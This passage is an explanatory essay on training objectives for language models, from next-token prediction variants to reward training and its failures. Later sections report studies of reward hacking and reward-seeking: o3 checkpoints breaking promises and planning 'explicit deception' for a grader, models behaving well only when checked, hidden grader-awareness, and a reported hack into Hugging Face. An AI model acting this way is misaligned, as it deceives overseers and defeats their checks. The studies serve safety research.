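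P̄ is a slowly updated copy of the same model that predicts without generating a thought first. If a thought raises the probability of the recorded token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log 2.5, or 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. The program samples several thoughts at the same point in the text and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The average reward equals the reduction in the ordinary prediction loss.

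They applied RLP to Qwen3-1.7B, a small base model, using a billion tokens of text and rewarding one prediction per document. Its average score on mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3 to 36.0 per cent, while further next-token training on the same text raised it only to 30.9. After the same post-training, the RLP model scored 42.5 per cent, the model given further next-token training 39.9 and the original 39.3.

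Writing thoughts takes a lot of computation, so comparing the two methods on the same text is unfair to ordinary training. In another test, the researchers gave ordinary training 35 times as much text to equalise the computation. RLP still scored higher, at 43.4 per cent against 38.0.

Scores before post-training can mislead, as they did with a larger model, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano, which has 12 billion weights. RLP raised its average from 42.8 to 61.3 per cent, but after post-training the lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. Much of the early gain may have come from learning to reason before answering, which post-training teaches anyway. RLP also lowered the score on one set of competition problems from 70.6 to 57.2 per cent before post-training. After post-training, the model trained with RLP did slightly worse on science questions when it sampled its answers, though better under greedy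 decoding.

RLP rewards reasoning only if it makes the recorded text easier to predict. Correct reasoning does this in a mathematics textbook, because the next line is usually correct, but it may not on the forum. Suppose the model's probabilities already match the frequencies of the replies, and a thought about Australian history raises the probability of Canberra to 0.8 and lowers the other two to 0.1 each. The expected loss rises from 1.03 to 1.68, so the thought receives an average reward of −0.65, even though its conclusion is right.

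### Rewarding a correct guess of the next passage

Reinforcement Pre-Training, which Qingxiu Dong and colleagues proposed in 2025, also has the model reason before it predicts, but rewards it only if its guess matches the text. Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe this reward as sparse, because a thought that makes the right token much more likely gets no reward if the final guess is wrong. Reinforcement Pre-Training also used a separate model to choose which tokens were hard enough to be worth predicting. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen3-1.7B with the same text, RLP scored 43.4 per cent and Reinforcement Pre-Training 41.7. With the same amount of computation, the scores were 42.9 and 35.7. Since these figures come from RLP's developers, they are better evidence for RLP than against Reinforcement Pre-Training in its original form.

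Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, have the model predict a whole sentence. In their method, RLPT, another language model judges whether the predicted sentence means the same as the beginning of the passage that follows. The reward is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. In some tasks, the model predicts the next sentence from the text before it, and in others it fills a gap using the text on both sides.

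Comparing meanings rather than exact wording changes which answer is most likely. Suppose 48 per cent of writers explain an eclipse correctly, in six equally common wordings, while 20 per cent repeat one wrong sentence word for word. The wrong sentence is the most likely single text, at 20 per cent against 8 per cent for each correct wording. But the correct explanation is the most likely meaning, so it gets the highest average reward under RLPT.

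Li and colleagues first trained base models to follow instructions, because the exercise requires that ability. RLPT then raised the score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights from 31.3 to 39.4 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 20.6 to 27.2 per cent on the 2024 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. These comparisons don't show how much the model would have improved if the same computation had gone into ordinary prediction.

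Developers can learn more by comparing RLPT with reward training on checked mathematical answers. That training alone brought the model to 27.6 per cent on the AIME problems, and running RLPT first brought it to 29.9 per cent. RLPT therefore added 2.3 percentage points, but most of its original gain overlapped with what reward training provides.

### Changing the reward hidden in the prediction loss

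Wu and colleagues, whose *Diversity or Precision?* showed that ordinary prediction training amounts to giving the recorded token a reward of 1/q, also tried changing that reward. Here q is the probability that the model currently gives the token. Their version is

(1/q)^((1 − q)^β).

When β is zero, this is the ordinary loss. A negative β increases the reward and makes the model more confident, while a positive β leaves its probabilities more spread out. With β at −0.25, a recorded token with a probability of 0.5 has a reward of 2.28 instead of 2. A separate experiment added a small penalty for tokens outside the model's 100 most likely ones.

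They trained models with up to 20 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, gave the larger ones another 100 billion tokens with more reasoning in them, and finished with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The models trained with β at −0.25 did better than those trained with β at 0.5, whose outputs were more varied, although a model with more varied outputs might be expected to learn more from reinforcement learning because it tries more approaches. The more varied models quickly lost their variety once reinforcement learning began, and their answers became much shorter. Penalising unlikely tokens also helped, most clearly in a model with 10 billion weights.

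After pretraining, the smallest model showed no benefit on average, scoring 31.4 per cent across a wide range of tests with β at −0.25 and 31.6 per cent with the ordinary loss. The evidence for the new reward comes mainly from larger models and from results after reinforcement learning.

All these objectives have different optimal answers on the Australian forum. The table shows the probabilities that each would favour if training succeeded completely:

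| Objective | Sydney | Canberra | "Not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| RLP | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Reshaped reward, β = −0.25 | 51% | 30% | 19% |
| Reinforcement Pre-Training or RLPT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for correct answers | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Reinforcement Pre-Training and RLPT do not train a model to match how often people say each thing, since a fixed reward for a match favours the most common reply. None of the objectives that score a model against recorded text favours a correct answer, such as Canberra for the capital of Australia, because it is correct.

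### Copying a chess engine or predicting the value of moves

Chess makes it possible to train on the best move directly. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This gave them 15.3 billion scored moves. They then compared transformers with three training targets:

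- Copying: predict which move Stockfish rates highest.
- Move values: predict the chance of winning after a given move. To play, a program scores every legal move and picks the highest.
- Position values: predict the chance of winning from a given position. To play, a program picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off.

The copying network uses the ordinary prediction loss, but every move it learns to predict is the one Stockfish rates best. The likely token and the best token are therefore the same by Stockfish's evaluation. Any remaining difference between the targets comes from how well the networks learn.

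With data from the same million games, a network with 9 million weights solved 65.7 per cent of chess puzzles when it learned by copying, 77.5 per cent with position values and 83.3 per cent with move values. But each position provides only one best move and about 30 move values, so the last network had far more data. Ruoss and colleagues repeated the comparison with 40 million examples for each target. The table gives the networks' ratings relative to the copying network:

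| Training target | Same games | Same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the best move | 0 | 0 |
| Position values | +257 | +264 |
| Move values | +492 | +252 |

Extra data explains about half of the advantage of training on move values. The remaining gap of about 250 rating points would give the stronger player an expected score of about 81 per cent. A likely reason for this gap is that a best-move label doesn't record how good the other moves are. If three moves have winning chances of 60, 59 and 5 per cent, training on the best move alone treats the second and third as equally wrong, while the values show that the second is nearly as good as the best and the third is a blunder.

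The formula for the loss mattered much less than what the network predicted. The value networks learned to predict which range the chance of winning fell into, so they too could use the ordinary log loss. With that loss, the move-value network solved 80.6 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 82.0 per cent for a variant that gives partial credit to neighbouring ranges and 80.8 per cent for squared error. A predictor can therefore be used to choose good actions if it predicts their consequences and another program picks the action with the best predicted consequences.

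The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. It was rated 2299 against other programs, still below the 2713 of the Stockfish version that supplied its training scores. Ruoss and colleagues think this kind of training is unlikely to take a network far beyond its source.

### Why ordinary text has no score for the best token

To use move values for language, developers would need a way to score possible next words as Stockfish scores chess moves. The rules of chess determine the result of every game, but a sentence in a novel, a letter or a railway timetable has no such result. When a character in a play tells a lie, the best next word could be the one that fools the other characters, pleases the audience or is true, and the text doesn't determine which of these to score.

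Even with an agreed aim, a token's value depends on what comes after it. Scoring the moves in the chess data at 50 milliseconds each took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single machine. At the same speed, scoring 100 possible tokens at each position in a trillion-token text would take about 158,000 years. Many machines could share the work, but each token would probably take longer than 50 milliseconds to score, because a program would have to finish the text in several ways and judge each version.

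Recorded text, by contrast, supplies a target for every token without further data collection. Li and colleagues say they take the reward from the text for this reason, because rewards based on human preferences or reference answers are too expensive to collect for a whole pretraining dataset. Developers use rewards for some mathematics and code because programs can check them easily. Developers can also mark passages as good or bad during pretraining, but these marks don't score alternatives that nobody wrote.

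Even in chess, a score for part of a task can be a poor substitute for a score for the whole task. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (*Beyond Search-Imitation*, 2026) started with a strong Leela Chess Zero network trained to imitate a search program's results. They then had it play against itself without searching and rewarded it according to the results of the games. In about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved the most at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in games.

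Solving puzzles is a reasonable measure of chess skill, and most players would expect good puzzle solvers to win more games. For text, developers would have to find measures that are reliable across medical advice, jokes, contracts and everything else people write. They could train another model to give the scores, but that model would have to learn from people's judgements, and many people on the Australian forum would approve of "Sydney".

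## What is gained and lost when a model is trained to aim at the best

Reward training makes a model better at earning a high score. If the score comes from a person or another model that makes mistakes, the answer with the highest score may be a bad one, and training will still make the model more likely to give it.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Suppose a model answers medical questions in one of three ways. Most of its answers are short and correct, with a true quality of 0.5. Some are correct and also explain the reasons, with a quality of 1. One in 100 is false and cites an invented study, with a quality of 0. The grader rewards detail but doesn't check citations, so it scores the three kinds of answer 0.5, 0.8 and 1, respectively.

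The table shows the result of training for this score with a KL penalty of strength b. As before, the optimum multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(score/b) and rescales the results.

| Policy | Short answer | Explained answer | Invented study | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| b = 0.2 | 33% | 61% | 6% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
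| b = 0.1 | 9% | 73% | 19% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| b = 0.05 | 0.2% | 35% | 65% | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| b = 0.02 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.001 |

Mild training improves the answers, because explained answers are better than short ones and also score higher. As the penalty weakens, the invented studies come to dominate, though they were too rare to matter at first. The score rises in every row, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress while the answers became useless. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

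Picking the best of several samples causes the same problem without any training. With four samples from the base model, average quality rises to 0.84. But with 100 samples, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one cites an invented study. The grader picks such a sample whenever there is one, so average quality falls to 0.37.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large model's scores as a stand-in for people's real preferences. They trained other models to imitate those scores, then optimised answers to score well with the imitations. As the optimisation got stronger, the large model's scores for those answers first rose and then fell.

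Developers can stop early, strengthen the penalty or improve the grader, but they need another measure of quality to know when to stop. The prediction loss has no such turning point, because as a model gets better at predicting its training text, the probability it gives to invented studies approaches their share of that text, and further training doesn't push it past that.

### Worse prediction, false confidence and less variety

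Reward training can also make a model worse at predicting text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on human feedback were worse than their base models at predicting the next token of ordinary documents. The study suggests that the trained models write coherent long answers by following a kind of blueprint, in which certain phrases recur every time they answer the same prompt. A model that nearly always begins an answer about headaches with "There are several possible causes" can easily continue from there, but it gives too little probability to the other ways people begin.

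A second drawback is poorer calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent are right about 70 per cent of the time. Suppose the evidence makes answer A 70 per cent likely and answer B 30 per cent likely. Prediction training favours those probabilities, while a reward for correct answers pushes the probability of A to 100 per cent, although A is right only 70 per cent of the time.

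OpenAI found that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points (GPT-4 Technical Report, 2023).

A different reward can avoid this. Suppose the model also states a confidence c and earns 1 − (c − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For answer A, the expected reward is

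0.7 [1 − (1 − c)²] + 0.3 [1 − c²],

which is highest at c = 0.7. The model's token probabilities may still be overconfident, but its stated confidence would be accurate.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on human feedback handled unfamiliar inputs better than models trained only to imitate good answers, but their outputs were much less varied. This may be a good trade for someone who wants one correct diagnosis, but it is a bad one for someone who wants twenty different ideas for a story.

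### Reasoning that people can no longer read

While the answers become more alike, the reasoning that leads to them can drift away from ordinary language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) studies the strange, apparently nonsensical wording that increasingly appears in models' written reasoning. This matters for safety because developers read that reasoning to check what a model is doing.

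If a program rewards only the final answer, a model can reason in clear English or in a private shorthand and earn the same reward, as long as it reaches the right answer. The reward therefore does nothing to keep the reasoning in English. Supervised fine-tuning, which applies the prediction loss to chosen examples, penalises a model for departing from their wording. Koller proved that reward training on checkable tasks permits unlimited drift, while supervised fine-tuning does not.

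In Koller's experiments, the drift appeared when the model was learning new reasoning tasks, where no one could get the base model to produce the desired behaviour. Reward training can also add the most on these tasks. Koller proved that developers can't limit the drift without limiting the expected reward, and concluded that keeping the reasoning readable would probably make the most advanced models perform worse.

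Quality can rise even when reward falls, though. In the medical example, strengthening the penalty from b = 0.05 to b = 0.2 lowers the average score from 0.93 to 0.71 but more than doubles the average quality. Readable reasoning could likewise justify some loss of reward if it helps people notice that a model is exploiting its grader.

### Exploiting a reward and seeking one

A model can exploit a flawed score without representing the score. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-hacking, where a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, where it works out what would earn a high reward and acts on that.

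Meinke's example of reward hacking without reward seeking is a well-known boat-racing program that learned to collect points by spinning in circles, though it had no concept of a reward. A coding model, by contrast, might consider cheating to pass the tests, work out that a grader would probably notice, and solve the task properly instead. That model is seeking reward but not hacking. If it concluded that the grader wouldn't notice, it would cheat, which would be both reward seeking and hacking.

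The honest program looks the same whether the model wrote it to please the grader or to help the user. Meinke argues that this makes reward-seeking a different kind of problem from older reward hacks, because a competent reward-seeker behaves well while someone is checking and badly when it predicts that the grader is absent or easy to fool. Meinke's example is an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that action, so Meinke thinks the models did it in pursuit of a high score.

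### Changing what a model has learned about its grader

To distinguish the two motives, researchers have to create cases where the grader rewards something different from what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition lets them test for reward-seeking without settling whether reward has become the network's goal.

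Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, using the ordinary prediction loss. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users preferred explicit loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks, which mentioned neither preference, and compared how often each used comprehensions. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should use them much more often than the second.

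Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models may recognise such a statement as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought the graders would reward this.

The researchers also needed documents in which two authorities disagree. In an early version, each document described only one authority. After reading that European Union law required comprehensions, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions. A model that aims to help users could similarly infer that users like whatever the grader likes. Documents in which users and the grader disagree rule out that explanation.

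Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It generally identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned that way, and the researchers think their training didn't fully overcome this. The method is therefore better at detecting a change in a model than at measuring how much it favours the grader.

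### Breaking a promise for the grader

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 versions of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law.

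Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints favoured the grader more strongly over each of the other authorities. The effects changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against EU law. If later checkpoints had simply learned more from any document, the effects in these conflicts should have grown too. The shift towards the grader was clear on short Python problems but small and inconsistent on some other tasks, including a set of more realistic programming exercises.

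Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In this task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then has to choose between keeping the promise and finishing its work. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed them. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

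| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues compare gaps like these using odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For the early checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high when the grader rewarded finishing the task. For the late one, they were about 68 times as high.

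The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before training on any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards finished work didn't make it dishonest. After training on documents about a grader with the opposite preference, it kept its promise nine times out of ten, even though those documents described leaders who preferred finished work. This honesty depended on what the grader was said to reward, so it might disappear if the model learned that nobody was grading.

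In one hand-picked transcript, the late checkpoint noted that the leadership treated a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, called its plan "explicit deception", and carried it out. Højmark and colleagues found a similar difference in a task where the model could falsify a regulatory report. These results don't measure how often the released o3 behaves this way, because the checkpoints had no safety training.

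### How general the effect is

Højmark and colleagues then tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. Reversing the documents shifted the use of comprehensions toward the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. Learning to cheat made both models more responsive to the grader's supposed taste in coding style, even though that taste had nothing to do with cheating.

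In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its training on checkable rewards, but did not reproduce the main result. This doesn't contradict the o3 result, since the two models were trained differently, but it is evidence against the idea that any reward training produces reward-seeking. Meinke, one of the o3 researchers, writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The Olmo result suggests that this claim is too broad, at least for models from outside the leading companies.

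Other companies' models also show signs of grader-awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations showed signs of it although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Someone who read only the written reasoning would therefore miss some cases. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

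### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

If some reward training produces reward-seeking and some doesn't, developers need to know what makes the difference. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a given trait more common. The post *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training selects for reward-seeking, and hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

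A simplified example shows why this might happen. Suppose each round of training doubles the strength of every tendency that succeeds in it. A habit that suits only one task starts out 100,000 times as strong as reward-seeking, the tendency to work out what the grader rewards. After 20 rounds on that task, both have doubled 20 times, so the habit is still 100,000 times as strong. If the 20 rounds are instead spread evenly over ten tasks, each with its own equally strong habit, each habit doubles only twice. Reward-seeking helps in every task, so it doubles 20 times and ends up about 2.6 times as strong as each habit.

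The example leaves out an important obstacle. A model rarely uses a weak tendency at first, so training has few chances to strengthen it. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make up for this initial rarity. The boundary at which reward-seeking takes over is roughly a straight line when rarity and variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales, so the variety needed grows roughly as a power of the rarity. If that power were one half, for instance, making reward-seeking 100 times rarer at the start would require ten times as much variety.

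Current training is very varied, with about a million environments for training models as agents, according to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026). But variety should also strengthen helpfulness, because helping the user works in many environments too. Reward-seeking has an advantage over helpfulness only where graders reward something other than what users want. Reducing the number of flawed graders could therefore matter as much as reducing variety, but neither the o3 experiment nor the toy model measures their relative effects.

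Reward-seeking may also be too narrow a category. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should take several similar motives just as seriously. A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward on its current task. A model could instead want developers to keep its current behaviour or use it more, and it could act differently from a reward-seeker on a task that nobody scores.

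### Why some researchers consider predictors safer

These findings strengthen the case for relying on prediction as much as possible. When the target is recorded text, developers don't have to write down everything people value in a form that a program can score. A predictor that gets better at its task matches the text more closely, while a stronger optimiser may just find more flaws in its grader.

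A base model's behaviour is also familiar, because it mostly imitates people. Some of those people are liars or careless doctors, but editors, courts and employers have long experience of dealing with them. Reward training can produce behaviour that nobody expected, like the spinning boat, or reasoning that nobody can read.

Critics reply that a portrayed character can do real damage. If a base model predicting a saboteur writes commands that delete files, and software runs them, the files are lost whether or not the network had any goal. A request for superhuman work might even lead an accurate predictor to portray a malign AI.

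The best answer to this is that a character depends on its context. A different prompt can replace a saboteur character, and adding good examples to the training text can make such characters less likely. By contrast, a network with a harmful goal of its own would carry that goal into every conversation and could hide it during tests. This answer is strongest for short conversations. When a model works for days and keeps notes, its notes become part of its context, and a bad character could last long enough to do a lot of harm.

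### Forecasts that make themselves true

Another argument for training on recorded text concerns predictions that change what they predict, like the stock forecast that causes a crash. Such a forecast can even reward a model for being inaccurate. Suppose a model forecasts whether a bank will fail, and the bank's customers read the forecast. If the model announces a probability q, some customers withdraw their money, and the real probability becomes

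f(q) = 0.2 + 0.7q.

A forecast of zero leads to a 20 per cent chance of failure, and a forecast of 100 per cent leads to a 90 per cent chance. The only accurate forecast is two thirds, because f(⅔) = ⅔.

If developers publish the forecast first and compute the loss from what then happens, the expected loss is

L(q) = −f(q) log q − [1 − f(q)] log(1 − q),

and its slope is

[q − f(q)] / [q(1 − q)] − f′(q) log [q / (1 − q)].

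The first part of the slope pushes the forecast towards accuracy and is zero when q equals f(q). The second part exists only because the forecast affects the outcome. At the accurate forecast of two thirds, it equals −0.7 × log 2, or about −0.49, so the model can lower its loss by raising its forecast. The loss is lowest at a forecast of about 96 per cent, when the bank fails 87 per cent of the time. The expected loss is then 0.45, compared with 0.64 for the accurate forecast. A model that learned to minimise this loss would therefore overstate the risk of failure and make the bank much more likely to fail.

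In ordinary prediction training, the text is already written, so f′(q) is zero and only the push towards accuracy remains. This avoids the simplest form of the problem.

A slower form of this effect can persist across successive models. Suppose the first model's forecast is 30 per cent, and 41 per cent of such banks fail as a result. A second model trained on those records forecasts 41 per cent, and 49 per cent fail. The third forecasts 49 per cent, and later forecasts approach two thirds. None of these models has learned to choose forecasts for their effect on the banks, but more banks fail than if nobody had published the first forecast.

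Reward training can bring back the incentive to steer events. If developers reward a model for the accuracy of forecasts it has already published, training strengthens the forecasts that scored well, including those that were accurate because they caused the event. Developers can avoid this by scoring only forecasts that nobody saw before the event, or by using past events that the model hasn't learned about.

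### Why others would not rely on predictors

People who doubt that predictors can replace reward training often point out that predictors are hard to direct. A base model continues buggy code with more bugs, and it answers a request for poison-making instructions as readily as a request for a cake recipe, if documents containing such requests usually include the answer. Reward training can teach a model to refuse the first request and answer the second well.

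Defenders of prediction could have the model forecast the results of several actions and let a separate program choose among them, as chess programs do. People could then inspect both the forecasts and the rule for choosing. But this brings back the problem with flawed graders. If one action in 100 has a forecast that is far too optimistic, a program that searches through many actions will probably find and choose it.

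The argument from refusals is also weakened by the fact that a model may refuse to give instructions for a poison because it has learned that graders check for this. Developers can't distinguish that from a more lasting reluctance by testing whether the model refuses. Supporters of reward training can answer that developers can still control a model that does what its grader rewards, by improving the grader. This works only if the model pursues reward on the current task, and only while it expects the grader to be there and to notice what it does.

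Perhaps the strongest objection to relying on pure predictors is that leading developers won't stop at pretraining. Lambert writes that, on balance, reinforcement learning now uses more computation than pretraining. Reflection AI's Beam had under four weeks of pretraining on 6,144 chips, then four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips of the same type, or at least 1.7 times as much chip time. A company that gave up reinforcement learning would have a less capable product than its competitors, so even a convincing safety case for pure prediction might have little effect on what developers do.

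Developers still choose how much reward training to do and what to reward. They could, for example, reward only results that a program can check thoroughly, accept a lower score to keep the reasoning readable, and reject any change that makes a model cater more to its grader's supposed preferences. A model trained only to predict text may no longer exist as a pure alternative. Developers now add written reasoning to the later part of prediction training to prepare models for reinforcement learning, and Lambert says it is unclear whether anyone, even inside the leading companies, still has a "true base model" with little ability to reason step by step.
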